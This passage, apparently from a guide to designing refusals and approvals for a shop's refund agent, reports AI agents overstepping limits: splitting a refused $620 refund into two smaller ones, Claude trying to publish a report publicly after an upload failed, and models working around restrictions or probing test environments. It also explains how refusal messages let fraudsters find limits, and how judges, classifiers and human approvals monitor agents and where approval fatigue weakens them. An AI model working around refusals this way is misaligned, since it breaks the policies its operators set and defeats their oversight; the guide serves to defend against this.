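Suppose the shop's software refuses the $620 refund but returns only "Error: request failed". The agent might reasonably infer that the payment service has a problem. It tries again, gets the same error, and then sends two refunds of $310, which the $500 rule allows. The agent has broken the shop's policy while trying to work around an apparent technical fault.

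Trying another way is often correct, since an agent that gave up at every error would be much less useful. In one test, Shlomov and colleagues found that CUGA failed some tasks because it used services that returned badly formed data or a 503 ("unavailable") error. When they added warnings to the tool descriptions, the agent switched to more reliable services and completed those tasks more consistently.

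The opposite mistake, taking an error for a refusal, hurts honest customers. If the payment service is down, the agent may tell the woman with the broken kettle that she isn't entitled to her $45.

Agentao therefore sends the model different messages for an invalid call, a call that the policy denied and a call that a person turned down. The shop could use similar categories:

| What happened | What the message should include | What the agent should do |
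|---|---|---|
| The order number is missing | The name of the missing argument | Correct the call and send it again |
| The payment service is down | That this is a fault and nobody has refused the refund | Retry later with the same idempotency key |
| The refund is over the customer's limit | The limit, and that a manager can decide | Offer to pass the request to a manager |
| The manager said no | That the decision is final | Tell the customer and stop |
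| The manager hasn't answered | That the request is waiting | Tell the customer and wait |

Agentao's messages for denied and cancelled calls also include an instruction telling the model not to attempt the same thing by other means. This instruction is worth including, but the model can ignore it, just as it can ignore a rule in the system prompt. Jin and colleagues did not measure how often models follow it.

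An accurate error message doesn't make every alternative acceptable either. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, failed, and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The judge in Claude Code's auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. The upload problem was a real fault, so looking for another way was reasonable, but the new action still needed its own check.

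### How much a refusal should explain

Telling an honest agent why its call was refused helps it finish its task. PolicyGuard does this with short messages about what is missing, and FORGE's airline results improved most in the tasks where it had blocked something. But a customer may get the agent to repeat anything it has read, so the shop should assume that fraudsters will see the reason too.

Revealing a fixed limit in a refusal hardly matters. Saltzer and Schroeder advised against depending on secrecy, and ScopeGate let no unauthorized call through even when the attacker received the reason for every refusal. Hiding the limit would achieve little, because a fraudster who hears only "yes" or "no" can find any whole-dollar limit up to $1,000 in about ten attempts by halving the range each time (2¹⁰ is 1,024), and some of those attempts would pay out.

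Explaining a refusal is riskier when the check is a language model, because a fraudster can use each explanation to improve the next attempt. Anthropic faced a similar choice in June, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards on requests about developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe visible safeguards, so these take time to make robust, whereas hidden ones let it launch quickly with few false positives. After criticism, Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". Fortune (2026) reports that the company made the safeguards visible and that flagged API requests would return a reason. These safeguards covered requests to the model, not tool calls, but the tradeoff is similar. Secrecy can give developers time to strengthen a weak check, but it also keeps honest users from knowing why their requests go wrong.

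Some reasons for refusing a tool call reveal private information. For example, the message "Order 3908 belongs to another customer" confirms that the order exists. The shop should return "no such order on this account" whether the order belongs to someone else or doesn't exist, and log the full reason for its staff.

### What an approval allows

An approval gives the agent new authority, so only someone who has that authority can give the approval. When the customer clicks "Accept $45 store credit", she confirms what she wants, but she has no authority to approve a $620 refund. The support manager can approve it because she may refund up to $2,000.

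The person who gives a coding agent a task usually also approves its actions. That works less well when the result affects others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the automated judge check Claude Code's actions for all his own coding, but checks them himself when Claude Code reviews a colleague's proposed change on his behalf.

The approval also has to specify what it covers and when it ends. Suppose the agent asks the manager about a $900 refund:

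| What she approves | What the agent can then do | When the approval should end |
|---|---|---|
| This call | Refund $900 on this order, once | After the refund, at a deadline, or if the claim changes |
| This kind of call | Make any number of refunds up to $900, including ones that injected text asks for | After a set time or a set total |
| Everything in this session | Use any tool the session offers | When the session closes or pauses |

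The shop should normally ask for the first kind, as Agentao's confirmation step does when it asks about one proposed call. Agentao's modes, such as read-only and full access, are broader grants. Agentao also saves the active permissions with each session so that work can pause and resume. Unless the application asks again, a permission granted on Friday could still apply when the session resumes on Monday.

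CUGA asks for approval of code, which can be harder to judge than a single call. If the code refunds every order in a list, one approval could cover ten refunds. The request should show the manager each order and the total.

An application needs a rule, set in advance, for what happens when nobody is available to approve an action. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a scheduler runs an agent overnight to write a daily summary. If a denied operation keeps the agent from finishing, the run fails visibly, and the scheduler can alert someone. Similarly, a shop that processes refunds overnight should hold any refund that needs approval until the manager is back, rather than treat her silence as approval.

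### Approval fatigue

Approval protects the shop only if the manager reads what she approves. Over time, people tend to stop paying close attention to approval requests, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue."

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic data showing that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of commands around the launch of auto mode, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97 percent. Most individual commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, but plans probably also give them more to disagree with.

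Anthropic's test with paid testers is better evidence, because every tester saw one clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated judge's rate stayed flat.

Requiring a person's approval as well as the judge's would have made almost no difference in this test. The judge alone blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0 percent). The testers refused only 6 of the commands it allowed, which would have raised the total to 943 (89.6 percent).

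Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Such harm occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, according to these grades. Users usually choose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. All these figures come from Anthropic, which was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own judge, but the gap in the test with paid testers is too large to dismiss for that reason.

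Frequent requests also push people towards broader approvals. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows certain shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

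The figures also affect how to interpret tests of other systems. The Flowsh test, for example, used a simulated approver who never made a mistake, whereas real approvers would make many.

The shop should let fixed rules decide most refunds and send the manager only the few that need her judgment. If she gets 50 requests a day and approves nearly all of them, the shop should probably change the rule that sends them to her. It can also test her attention now and then with a dummy refund that she should refuse.

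### Agents that work around a refusal

Refusing a call doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and systems in ways the company didn't intend. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic classes most of these behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

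Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the account doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs affected, so it shows that models do this but not how often. The cases also came from a developer's own tests and internal use, and a shop's agent with two or three tools would have far fewer ways around a restriction.

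Even so, to prevent a result, the shop has to block every call the agent could use to reach it. After the $620 refund fails, the agent might split the refund into smaller ones, issue store credit, send a free replacement or lower the price of the customer's next order. The shop's cap on the total value it returns on each order therefore has to count all of these.

The shop can also treat repeated refusals as a warning. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter response for the company's own tests. When a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task so that the agent can't look for another route, and alerts a person. The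 shop could reasonably disable the agent's refund and credit tools after a second refusal on the same order and hand the chat to a member of staff.

According to Rijo, Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches this behaviour.
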